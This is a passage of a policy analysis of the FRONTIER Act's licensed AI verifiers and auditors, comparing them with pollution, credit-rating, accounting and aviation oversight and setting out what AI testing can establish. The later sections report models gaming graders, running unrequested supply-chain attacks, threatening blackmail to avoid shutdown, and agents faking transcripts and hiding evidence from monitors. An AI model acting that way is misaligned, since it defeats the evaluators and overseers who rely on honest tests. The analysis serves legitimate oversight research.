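The second layer would start much later than the first. In the same example, the under secretary would have 180 days, until August 28, 2027, to write the licensing rules. The bill sets no deadline for granting the first license, so an under secretary who disliked the system could delay it indefinitely by finding every applicant inadequate. Suppose the under secretary licensed an IVO with room for new clients on March 1, 2028. Oak would then have until March 1, 2029, to hire one, and the first regular report might not arrive until that September, two and a half years after the bill became law.

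After that, the IVO would decide how often to report based on the risks it saw, but would have to report at least every six months. The under secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident, to check whether Oak had made promised corrections, or to reproduce earlier findings. The under secretary could presumably use that power to get a second opinion from a different IVO, though this isn't explicit in the bill.

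But Oak would not need a favorable assessment before releasing a model. If it finished a much more capable model in the month after a report, it could start selling the model while the IVO was still studying it.

### Licenses and conflicts of interest

An organization applying for a license would have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods and how it would keep them up to date. The plan would also have to explain how the organization would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them, and describe its staff's qualifications. The under secretary could convene expert panels on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, to advise on granting or revoking licenses.

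The applicant would also have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and revenue and audit their staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. Congress would leave most of the details to the under secretary, whose regulations would need to settle, for example, whether an engineer who left Oak last year can assess Oak this year, and whether an IVO's director can own shares in one of Oak's competitors.

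The bill bans paying more for a good result only in its audit provisions. The section on IVOs does not expressly prohibit it, even though an IVO's judgment is much harder for others to check. The under secretary could add the ban as a conflict-of-interest rule, but Congress has little reason to leave that decision to the under secretary. Even with a ban, a larger problem would remain, because an IVO must be independent of the industry while depending on fees from a few of its biggest companies.

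The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or if new technology had made its methods obsolete. The under secretary would also have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified did not meet the bill's standard for catastrophic risk. The IVO could defend itself by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, which the developer failed to make.

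This defense gives an IVO a good reason to report problems that its client would rather hide. It could also encourage IVOs to list many minor weaknesses so that they can later point to the one that mattered. A developer that receives 200 recommendations may not know which five are urgent. The under secretary could deal with this by requiring IVOs to rank their findings by severity.

Losing the license would be the main punishment for careless work, because the bill protects IVOs from most lawsuits. If a model that an IVO had assessed caused a catastrophe, victims could sue the IVO only for death or serious injury, and only if they proved willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Businesses could not recover financial losses from the IVO, however large. Without some protection, few organizations might accept the work, since one lawsuit over a pandemic could bankrupt any of them.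 But the immunity also covers ordinary negligence, and the yearly auditors would get no equivalent protection.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, would report each year on whether this market was working. It would count the licensed IVOs, assess whether they could meet demand, and look for barriers to new competitors and threats to independence. The first report would be due a year after enactment, possibly before any IVO had been licensed, so later reports would be more useful. If the top tier has only about five companies, an IVO that loses one client may lose a fifth of its available customers. The GAO could recommend changes to the law if this made IVOs reluctant to criticize their clients.

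### Access to records and models

Evaluators can establish little if they see only what the developer chooses to show them. The bill would give both kinds of evaluator timely access to the materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for their work, but the restrictions a developer could impose would differ between the two.

Maple could forbid its auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the building, citing the need to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. Oak would have less freedom, because its restrictions on the IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would also have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report, so the under secretary would learn of it.

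The bill does not list the kinds of access that testing a model requires. To check Oak's safeguards against biological weapons, an IVO might want:

- the version that customers use, to see whether its safeguards work
- a version without those safeguards, to learn what the model could do if someone removed them
- enough computing power to run thousands of trials
- the logs of Oak's own tests, including the ones that went badly

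All four could come under "systems" or "records". But Oak might argue that the second is too dangerous to hand over, or that the IVO could manage with fewer trials. The bill summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says IVOs would have access "at any time", which is stronger than the bill's wording, "timely access upon request". Oak could face fines for refusing a legitimate request, but somebody would first have to decide whether the request was necessary. A short list in the statute or the regulations of what IVOs are guaranteed access to would prevent many of these disputes.

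An IVO could hire specialists for part of an assessment. A small biology laboratory might test the model's knowledge of viruses while the IVO examined Oak's governance. The IVO's license application would have to name its proposed subcontractors, and the IVO would remain responsible for their work. Subcontractors would have to meet the same rules as the IVO on confidentiality, qualifications and conflicts of interest. This would let small groups take part without running a whole assessment. However, strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude some of the few people who know the subject, because many of them have worked for AI companies.

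### What happens after a finding

The IVO would send its report to Oak and the under secretary simultaneously, so Oak could not bury a bad report. The lead assessor would have to sign it and certify that it omitted nothing important. Suppose the report arrived on June 1 and recommended stronger protection for Oak's model weights:

- By June 15, Oak would have to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do about the recommendation.
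- Within seven days of receiving that answer, the IVO would give Oak a signed opinion on whether those steps were adequate.
- By July 1, Oak would have to send the under secretary its own report, including the IVO's opinion, and publish a summary and redacted copy of the original assessment.

The public would therefore learn about the weakness but might never learn whether Oak had fixed it. The publication requirement doesn't cover the IVO's later opinion or the supplemental report that an IVO must submit within seven days of concluding that an earlier finding no longer holds. Journalists could not get these documents from the government either, because the bill exempts assessment reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the supplemental reports. Congress could close this gap by requiring Oak to publish a redacted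 version of the opinion too.

It is also unclear whether Oak would have to follow the recommendation. Oak must respond and cannot misrepresent what it has done. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but that phrase appears among the rules for licensing IVOs and may apply only to IVOs. If so, Oak could reply that it planned to do nothing, receive an opinion that this was inadequate, and send both to the government without breaking the provisions on assessments.

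Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants Congress to give the government more ways to make companies correct weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". This gap is one of the most important in the bill, because the IVO's greatest advantage is that it might notice a problem months before anyone is in danger, when it is easy to correct.

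An IVO has the strongest duty to act when it determines that a model falls short of the risk standard in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. For example, it might discover that one of Oak's models had copied itself to outside servers and was attacking a power grid. The IVO must refer the matter to the commerce secretary as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours at most. The secretary would then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, so it could debate the evidence for three weeks and still meet the deadline. An IVO could also refer less urgent violations of the IVO provisions to the attorney general, but would not have to.

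Maple's auditor would have no such duty. An auditor reading access logs might be the first outsider to notice that someone had stolen a model. The bill would let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially. But Maple could impose confidentiality requirements on its auditor, and the bill has no express exception for warning the government of a danger. Congress could extend the 72-hour duty to auditors without requiring them to hold a license.

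### Where the idea of licensed verifiers came from

In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation. The government would set a target, such as an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars, license private regulators, and require each company to buy the services of one of them. The regulators would compete to find better ways of meeting the target, and the government would monitor the results and withdraw licenses from regulators that failed to meet it.

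Hadfield and Clark were trying to solve the problem that legislatures write rules slowly and agencies struggle to hire engineers. An organization selling regulatory services could change its methods as quickly as the technology changed. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, makes the same case for the FRONTIER Act, arguing that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work".

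Catastrophic risk is harder to regulate through such a market than road accidents, because a government can compare private regulators by counting crashes over a year but cannot wait for several pandemics to compare IVOs. The under secretary would therefore have to judge IVOs partly by their methods, which requires some of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply. IVOs would also have less power than the private regulators that Hadfield and Clark imagined, because they would recommend corrections instead of setting binding rules.

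Two California bills signed in September 2026 brought the idea into state law. One of them, State Sen. Jerry McNerney's SB 813, deals with private verification. As he proposed it in 2025, the state would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. Developers could have chosen whether to seek certification, and those that got it would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm the model caused. The FRONTIER Act would instead make assessment compulsory for the largest developers and protect the IVO, rather than the developer, from lawsuits.

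AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require AI auditors to enroll with a state agency and let people report an enrolled auditor's misconduct, under the version the Assembly passed in 2025. For a year after auditing a company, an auditor could not take a job there. This conflict-of-interest rule is more specific than any the FRONTIER Act applies to yearly auditors.

Congress has also considered a voluntary approach. In 2024, Sen. John Hickenlooper and Sen. Shelley Moore Capito, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy AI (VET AI) Act. Under the bill, NIST would write voluntary guidelines for testing inside companies and for outside evaluators, and an advisory committee would recommend criteria for certifying those evaluators. Developers would not have to hire an outside evaluator. The guidelines would still help a compulsory system,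 because auditors under the FRONTIER Act would be expected to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", and few exist so far.

### What critics want and what Trahan would change

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on frontier AI auditing, called the FRONTIER Act the strongest federal proposal to date. It also asked the sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions and to keep state laws in force until federal replacements are ready, according to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The second request matters because of the long wait for the first IVO. If federal law displaced state requirements in 2027 and IVOs started work in 2029, the largest developers could spend two years with less outside checking than their home states had required.

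Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, sees outside evaluation as a fast way to build expertise and to learn what AI companies do with unreleased models. ARI is less satisfied because developers would still decide themselves whether to release a model. Obernolte wants to protect the public while giving developers "clear rules of the road", according to a statement from his office. A government decision on every release would make the rules less predictable for companies, but it would catch dangers that a report every six months might miss.

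Trahan has responded by revising the bill. Her plan to leave stricter state laws in force would largely meet AVERI's concern about the gap. The main evaluation measures in the revision she outlined on November 19 are guaranteed access for evaluators, a duty to recommend corrections, and government assignment of evaluators.

The first two would change less than they seem to, because the July bill already gives IVOs a right of access and requires their reports to include the corrective actions they recommend. The revision could still improve the bill by specifying the kinds of model access an evaluator must get, or by extending the reporting duty to yearly auditors, who would otherwise decide whether to recommend anything. Neither change would help much if developers could still ignore the recommendations.

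Having the government assign IVOs would be a major change. Under the July bill, Oak could interview every IVO and hire the one whose methods seemed least demanding. It could also replace an IVO that wrote a harsh report, as long as the replacement was also licensed. If the government made the choice, an IVO would no longer need to please Oak to keep its contract, even if Oak still paid for the work.

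Assignment would also remove the competition for clients that Fathom wants, so IVOs would need another reason to improve, such as more assignments for those that find serious weaknesses. The government could choose poorly or favor organizations that share its politics. If only one IVO has a license and enough staff, it will get the job no matter who chooses. The bill text will need to specify who makes the assignments, how long they last, and whether a developer can object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor.

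Other proposals are less specific. Anthropic's draft provides for registered evaluators. If registration means only filing information with an agency, as it does for developers under the FRONTIER Act, new evaluators could start quickly, but the public would have little assurance that they were competent. The SAFE AI Act outline also includes outside checks, but Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer have not yet published the bill text that would set evaluators' powers. They could adopt the FRONTIER Act's licensing rules, or avoid the delay in its second layer by letting qualified evaluators start under temporary licenses.

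## Whether evaluators paid by the companies can be independent

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, an IVO that wrote a harsh report about Oak, the invented very large developer, could lose Oak's business. Other IVOs would infer that Oak wants lenient reports. They could please Oak without lying, because judgments about risk are open to interpretation and an assessor who needs the work can settle each doubtful point in the client's favor.

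An evaluator that takes no fee can also lack independence if it relies on a developer's goodwill for access to unreleased models. The bill would give IVOs a legal right of access, which would reduce that reliance but not any dependence on developers' fees.

Reformers in other industries have proposed several remedies:

- The government or a lottery assigns the evaluator, so the company can't pick a lenient one.
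- Companies pay into a common fund, which pays evaluators a fee set in advance.
- Evaluators rotate, giving up each client after a few years.
- Someone else repeats part of the work and compares the results.
- Evaluators are liable for false reports, through fines, lawsuits or the loss of a license.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many of its more polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different way of hiring auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

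Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements, since plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit and the full set at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. This happened under rules that looked strict. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, the regulator could disqualify auditors who cheated, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row.

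The researchers studied 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half in a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. A lottery assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat fee from a central pool that covered the cost of the audit. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

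Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare auditors' honesty under the two arrangements.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 240 | 233 |
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A lottery |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees, from the plant | 45,000 rupees, from a central pool |
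| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

In the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that 59 percent exceeded it. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent across all pollutants. Audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported more honestly at plants assigned to them by the lottery, so the improvement can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

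About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell, but the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants", but the paper does not support that figure for air.

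Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which gave plants a reason to respond to honest reports mainly when their pollution was far above the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was just above the limit.

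The researchers introduced the lottery, the central pool and the repeat checks together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. That evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomize the timing. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because a central pool does little if a plant can still choose a lenient auditor, and a lottery does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

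Auditors filed the false reports while rotation and the threat of disqualification were already in force, so the experiment does not support relying on either alone. It gives only limited support to Trahan's plan for the government to assign IVOs, unless her bill text adds a fixed fee and repeat checks.

Gujarat adopted the reforms statewide in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors at random, so officials cannot choose who audits a plant, and plants pay a fixed price.

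### Credit ratings and the lottery that became a study

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the company selling the debt usually chooses and pays the agency. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, the three largest agencies gave their top rating to many securities built from risky home loans, then downgraded a lot of them to below investment grade. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024) cites reporting that complex products like these brought in 53 percent of Moody's revenue by early 2007. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 states that the ratings had "proven to be inaccurate" and had contributed significantly to the mismanagement of risk (U.S. Code).

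The conflict of interest was one of several causes. The agencies also used flawed models and, like many respected observers, believed that house prices would keep rising. Their ratings of ordinary corporate bonds reportedly held up better, even though issuers commonly pay for those too. Analysts had decades of experience with corporate bonds but very little with the new securities. This is a bad sign for AI, because evaluators would be judging even newer products.

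On May 13, 2010, the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment to stop sellers from choosing their credit rating agency. The amendment, by Sen. Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, would have created a board under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to assign an agency for each initial rating. The board would have had to consider a lottery or a rotating system, according to Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board*. The Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Amendment Ending Credit Rating Conflicts of Interests Passes Senate* (2010) lists Schumer, Wyden and Sanders among the co-sponsors. All three will have leading roles in the next Senate.

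Standard & Poor's, one of the three large agencies, objected that assignment would weaken competition and make ratings more alike. It also warned that investors would assume the government had endorsed the result, according to International Business Times' *Senate Wall Street reform bill hits credit raters*. Sen. Christopher Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat who wrote the larger bill, saw merit in the idea but wanted more study. House and Senate negotiators then replaced the board with a two-year study, the Star Tribune reported.

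The final law told the SEC to set up an assignment system after the study, but only as it found "necessary or appropriate in the public interest". SEC staff delivered the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* in December 2012, with a note on the cover that the commission itself had expressed no view. According to the Congressional Research Service, the staff thought random assignment might reduce the conflict but might also fail, because sellers could hire additional agencies to publish more favorable ratings. The staff mainly recommended holding a roundtable, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a guide by the law firm Chapman and Cutler. The SEC held one in May 2013 but did not go on to write a rule.

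If Trahan wants the government to assign IVOs, her bill should require it by a fixed date instead of leaving the decision to the under secretary. It should also address additional assessments, because Oak could otherwise respond to a harsh one by paying a friendlier organization for another and publicizing that.

Dodd-Frank also exposed the rating agencies to the same liability that accountants face for serious errors in the documents companies file when they sell securities. The three big agencies then refused to let sellers put ratings in those documents. Because the SEC required ratings in the documents for asset-backed securities, the refusal threatened to shut down the market for new ones. The SEC promised not to enforce the requirement, and that promise was still in effect in 2024. The agencies could refuse because hardly anyone else could rate the securities. Two or three licensed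 IVOs would have the same power if Congress required developers to use them and then exposed the IVOs to lawsuits they found unacceptable.

### Company auditors before and after Enron

Public companies also pay the accounting firms that check their books. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt the following year after using accounting methods that Andersen had approved. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 in response to "major failures in corporate financial reporting", as GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) puts it.

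Before the act, the auditing profession largely policed itself. The act created a nonprofit board to register auditors, inspect their work and fine them. It also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. SEC rules under the act bar auditors from selling their clients ten other kinds of service, including bookkeeping and the design of financial systems (FindLaw). The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, though the firm can stay, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020).

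Three former SEC chairmen wanted Congress to make the firms rotate too. Congress asked GAO to study the idea, and almost all of the largest accounting firms and big public companies told GAO that the costs would probably exceed the benefits (GAO). Both groups had reasons to prefer the existing arrangement, but they had a fair point that a new firm lacks its predecessor's years of knowledge about the client. GAO advised regulators to first spend several years watching how the act's other reforms worked (GAO), and the United States still doesn't require firms to rotate.

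The audited company therefore still pays its auditor, and the main change is that an outside body now inspects the auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary would oversee IVOs in a similar way, but the yearly auditors would have no such overseer. Congress could at least copy the list of barred services to close the bill's possible gap on consulting.

### Boeing's employees and the Federal Aviation Administration

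The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers help certify their own planes. Under this program, which Congress mandated, some Boeing employees act on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays them. Their conflict of interest is more direct than an IVO's would be.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 (JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)). After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)).

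The investigators also found "inherent conflicts of interest" and several cases in which Boeing's authorized representatives, the employees who act for the FAA, had not told the agency about safety problems. Business Jet Traveler reports that one of them raised concerns inside the company in 2016 but never passed them on to the FAA. An IVO would have less opportunity to withhold problems, because its reports would go to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. Maple's yearly auditor would be more like the Boeing employee, since it would report to Maple and have no duty to warn anyone else.

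Some of the failures happened inside the government. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The government paid these managers, and they still gave in to a large and important company, so having the government assign evaluators would not guarantee independence either. An under secretary who wanted to please Oak could keep assigning it the mildest IVO, though a lottery like Gujarat's would make that harder.

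The plane had also met the formal requirements, and an honest evaluator can't make up for requirements that are too weak. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe", said the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, an Oregon Democrat, according to Good Morning America.

### The case for private evaluators

Supporters of private evaluation can accept all of this and still prefer it to the alternative. Private organizations set their own salaries and don't have to follow federal hiring procedures. If a new model proved unexpectedly good at designing viruses, an IVO could hire a virologist within weeks, at a salary closer to what AI companies pay. Independence is of little use if the evaluator can't understand the model. A common fund would preserve this advantage only if its fees were generous, as in Gujarat, where the flat fee was nearly twice what plants had been paying.

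Concern for their reputations may also keep evaluators honest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent auditors' reputations depend almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat's corrupted market. They expect reputation to matter more in markets with few firms, but say recent American experience shows that it isn't enough without a regulator.

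An evaluator's independence depends largely on whose opinion it cares about. If developers are its only customers, a reputation for leniency could help it more than one for rigor. Insurers, hospitals or government buyers might value a strict assessment, but they would need to see enough of the report to recognize one. Lenient evaluators also usually lose their reputation only after the damage has happened. Arthur Andersen lost its audit business in 2002, after Enron's investors had already lost their money. A lenient IVO might likewise look as good as a strict one until a catastrophe.

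### What carries over to frontier AI

The Gujarat finding that the same firm can be honest or dishonest, depending on who hires it and whether anyone checks, probably applies to AI evaluators too. But the state had hundreds of plants and 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more firms volunteered than the researchers needed. By contrast, the top tier of the FRONTIER Act might contain five developers.

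Suppose the government has licensed four IVOs. One was founded by former Oak engineers, and a director of another owns shares in Oak's main competitor. Excluding those two for conflicts of interest leaves two, and Oak would soon know the staff of both. A lottery would still help, because neither IVO could improve its chance of future work by pleasing Oak. But if one withdrew, the other would get the work without a lottery. GAO's yearly reports on the market would show Congress whether this was happening.

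Rotating whole organizations would be difficult for the same reason, and a new IVO might spend months learning how Oak's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when getting to know a client is expensive. Rotating only the lead assessor, as accounting firms rotate partners, would preserve more of that knowledge.

People also move between evaluators and developers. An assessor who hopes to work at Oak next year has a reason to be lenient, even if a common fund pays for the assessment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends public registers of conflicts, limits on selling other services to clients, and cooling-off periods before staff can switch between evaluator and developer. It also notes that many experts in the field own shares in AI companies. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so barring their owners from assessing that company or its competitors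 would be more practical than banning ownership outright. With only five developers, though, this might leave those experts few assessments to work on.

Repeat checks are the hardest remedy to apply to AI evaluation. In Gujarat, a college could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later to check the auditor's number. If the law made developers keep access logs and a saved copy of the model, a second evaluator could check parts of an AI evaluation in a similar way, by reading the same logs or rerunning the same test. Five developers with two IVO reports each a year would produce only ten reports, so checking a few findings in every report would be better than rechecking a fifth of the reports in full.

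There is no equivalent reading for whether Oak's safeguards are good enough. If one IVO approves them and another does not, nobody can tell from the disagreement alone which was too lenient. A bonus for matching the second opinion, like the one Gujarat paid for accuracy, could make matters worse, because each IVO would earn more by guessing what the other would write.

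## What outside testing can and cannot establish

An evaluator with no reason to please Oak could still miss a danger. The value of a reassuring result depends on what the evaluator tested, how it scored the answers and what the developer let it see.

### Tests of what a model can do

A capability test measures how many tasks of a given kind a model completes. Success proves that the model can do the task, but failure proves less, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, more computing power or different tools. If Oak's new model fails 100 tasks on planning virus experiments, the IVO can conclude that the model couldn't do those tasks under those conditions, but not that a trained biologist who worked with the model for months would also fail.

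METR (2026) encountered a different problem, cheating, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR measures this ability as a "time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests used for grading. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

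METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The second interval is so wide because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

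Suppose a regulation required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Sol would be exempt under METR's usual method but covered under the other two. The regulator would have to decide how to score cheating before the test, or the developer and the IVO could argue for whichever method suited them.

Models may behave differently when they recognize a test, so a law that relies on test results should not treat a test that finds no problems as proof that the model will behave the same way in use. Evaluators would also need evidence from real use, such as the developer's monitoring logs.

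### Tests of safeguards and behavior

Other tests examine the safeguards meant to stop people from misusing a model's dangerous abilities. Testers may try to trick a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent, or to get past its classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests. If they fail, the evaluator knows that this team couldn't break these safeguards in the time it had. Criminals would have more time, and once one of them found a method, others could copy it.

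Testers also switch the classifiers off to see how the model behaves without them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and reported the results in September. In a simulated environment, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the exercise. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

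OpenAI's own testing suggested the reverse. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, according to OpenAI, Sol went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. The two sets of results can both be right, because they measured different things. But someone who saw only OpenAI's figures would think Astra was the safer model, the opposite of what AISI's results suggest.

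AISI's result does not show how often the public version would attack anyone, because customers get the model with its classifiers on. The result is more relevant to internal use, where developers sometimes run models with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). It is also relevant to theft, because someone who stole the model's weights could run it without OpenAI's separate filters.

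An alarming result can mislead people too. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave several models access to the emails of a fictional user who was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose him. The lead author said in Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that the team had kept closing off the model's other options. The test showed what the model would attempt when it had few alternatives, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. In July 2025, AISI had criticized similar tests, partly because many had no control conditions.

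Testing groups of agents is harder still. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from one model to many agents adds sources of variation to the results. An IVO that tested Oak's agents one at a time could give each a good report and miss what they would do once they found a way to communicate.

### Reviews of a company's records

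An evaluator can also check a company's claims against the company's internal records. When METR (2025) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company gave it unredacted internal documents, answered questions in writing and let it interview key employees. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot on the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

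An evaluator that reviews a company's records can at best say that they support the company's claims. It usually can't say that the records are complete, because the company chose which ones to hand over. The public also has to trust the evaluator's reading of evidence it can't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined a report by Anthropic that relied heavily on unpublished material, including a survey of how staff use the company's models. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out.

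Internal records matter more as models improve. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehavior was easy to see and that OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, especially since OpenAI reported an incident in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence. METR considers it impossible to distinguish better behavior from better concealment with a traditional test before release, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

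Most of Maple's yearly audit would be a records review. Auditors could confirm from the records that Maple had run a retest its framework required, but they could learn little about whether the retest was any good, or whether Maple had run an earlier one and deleted the result.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach

An investigation after an incident tries to explain a known failure. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed example so far. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models.

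The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board that the agents had improvised inside a software storage system. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

They found that many of the agents had received hacking tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. These agents looked for a way to fool the automated scorer, and hundreds of others joined them. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained the answer, so they researched how to fake or delete parts of those transcripts. OpenAI apparently never built that check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

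The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and on the last visit supplied a much larger set of transcripts after METR had pointed out gaps. During that visit, the team learned that "PHASEONE" referred to an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the work. If the investigation had ended after two days, the team would still have thought it was the name of a stage in one of the agents' projects.

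METR listed several limits on its findings:

- OpenAI set the scope. It excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes.
- The transcripts covered a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. More than 7 percent of them contained actions that the agents had faked as experiments.
- The agents had administrator access to the storage system by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the message board. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the messages but couldn't rule it out.
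- Most transcripts were far too long to read, so METR relied on AI agents to analyze them. One missed a large amount of data, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for this analysis, although copies of the same model made up about 5 percent of the attackers. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies but was not confident it would have detected them.

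The investigation therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did and how they reasoned. It can't show what in their training made them behave that way, or whether OpenAI's fixes will prevent a repeat. METR has since said that a fuller investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators might also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behavior changed.

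METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this concern affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. Under the IVO proposal, the under secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after a critical safety incident, so an IVO would not depend on an invitation.

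### How access limits what an evaluator can conclude

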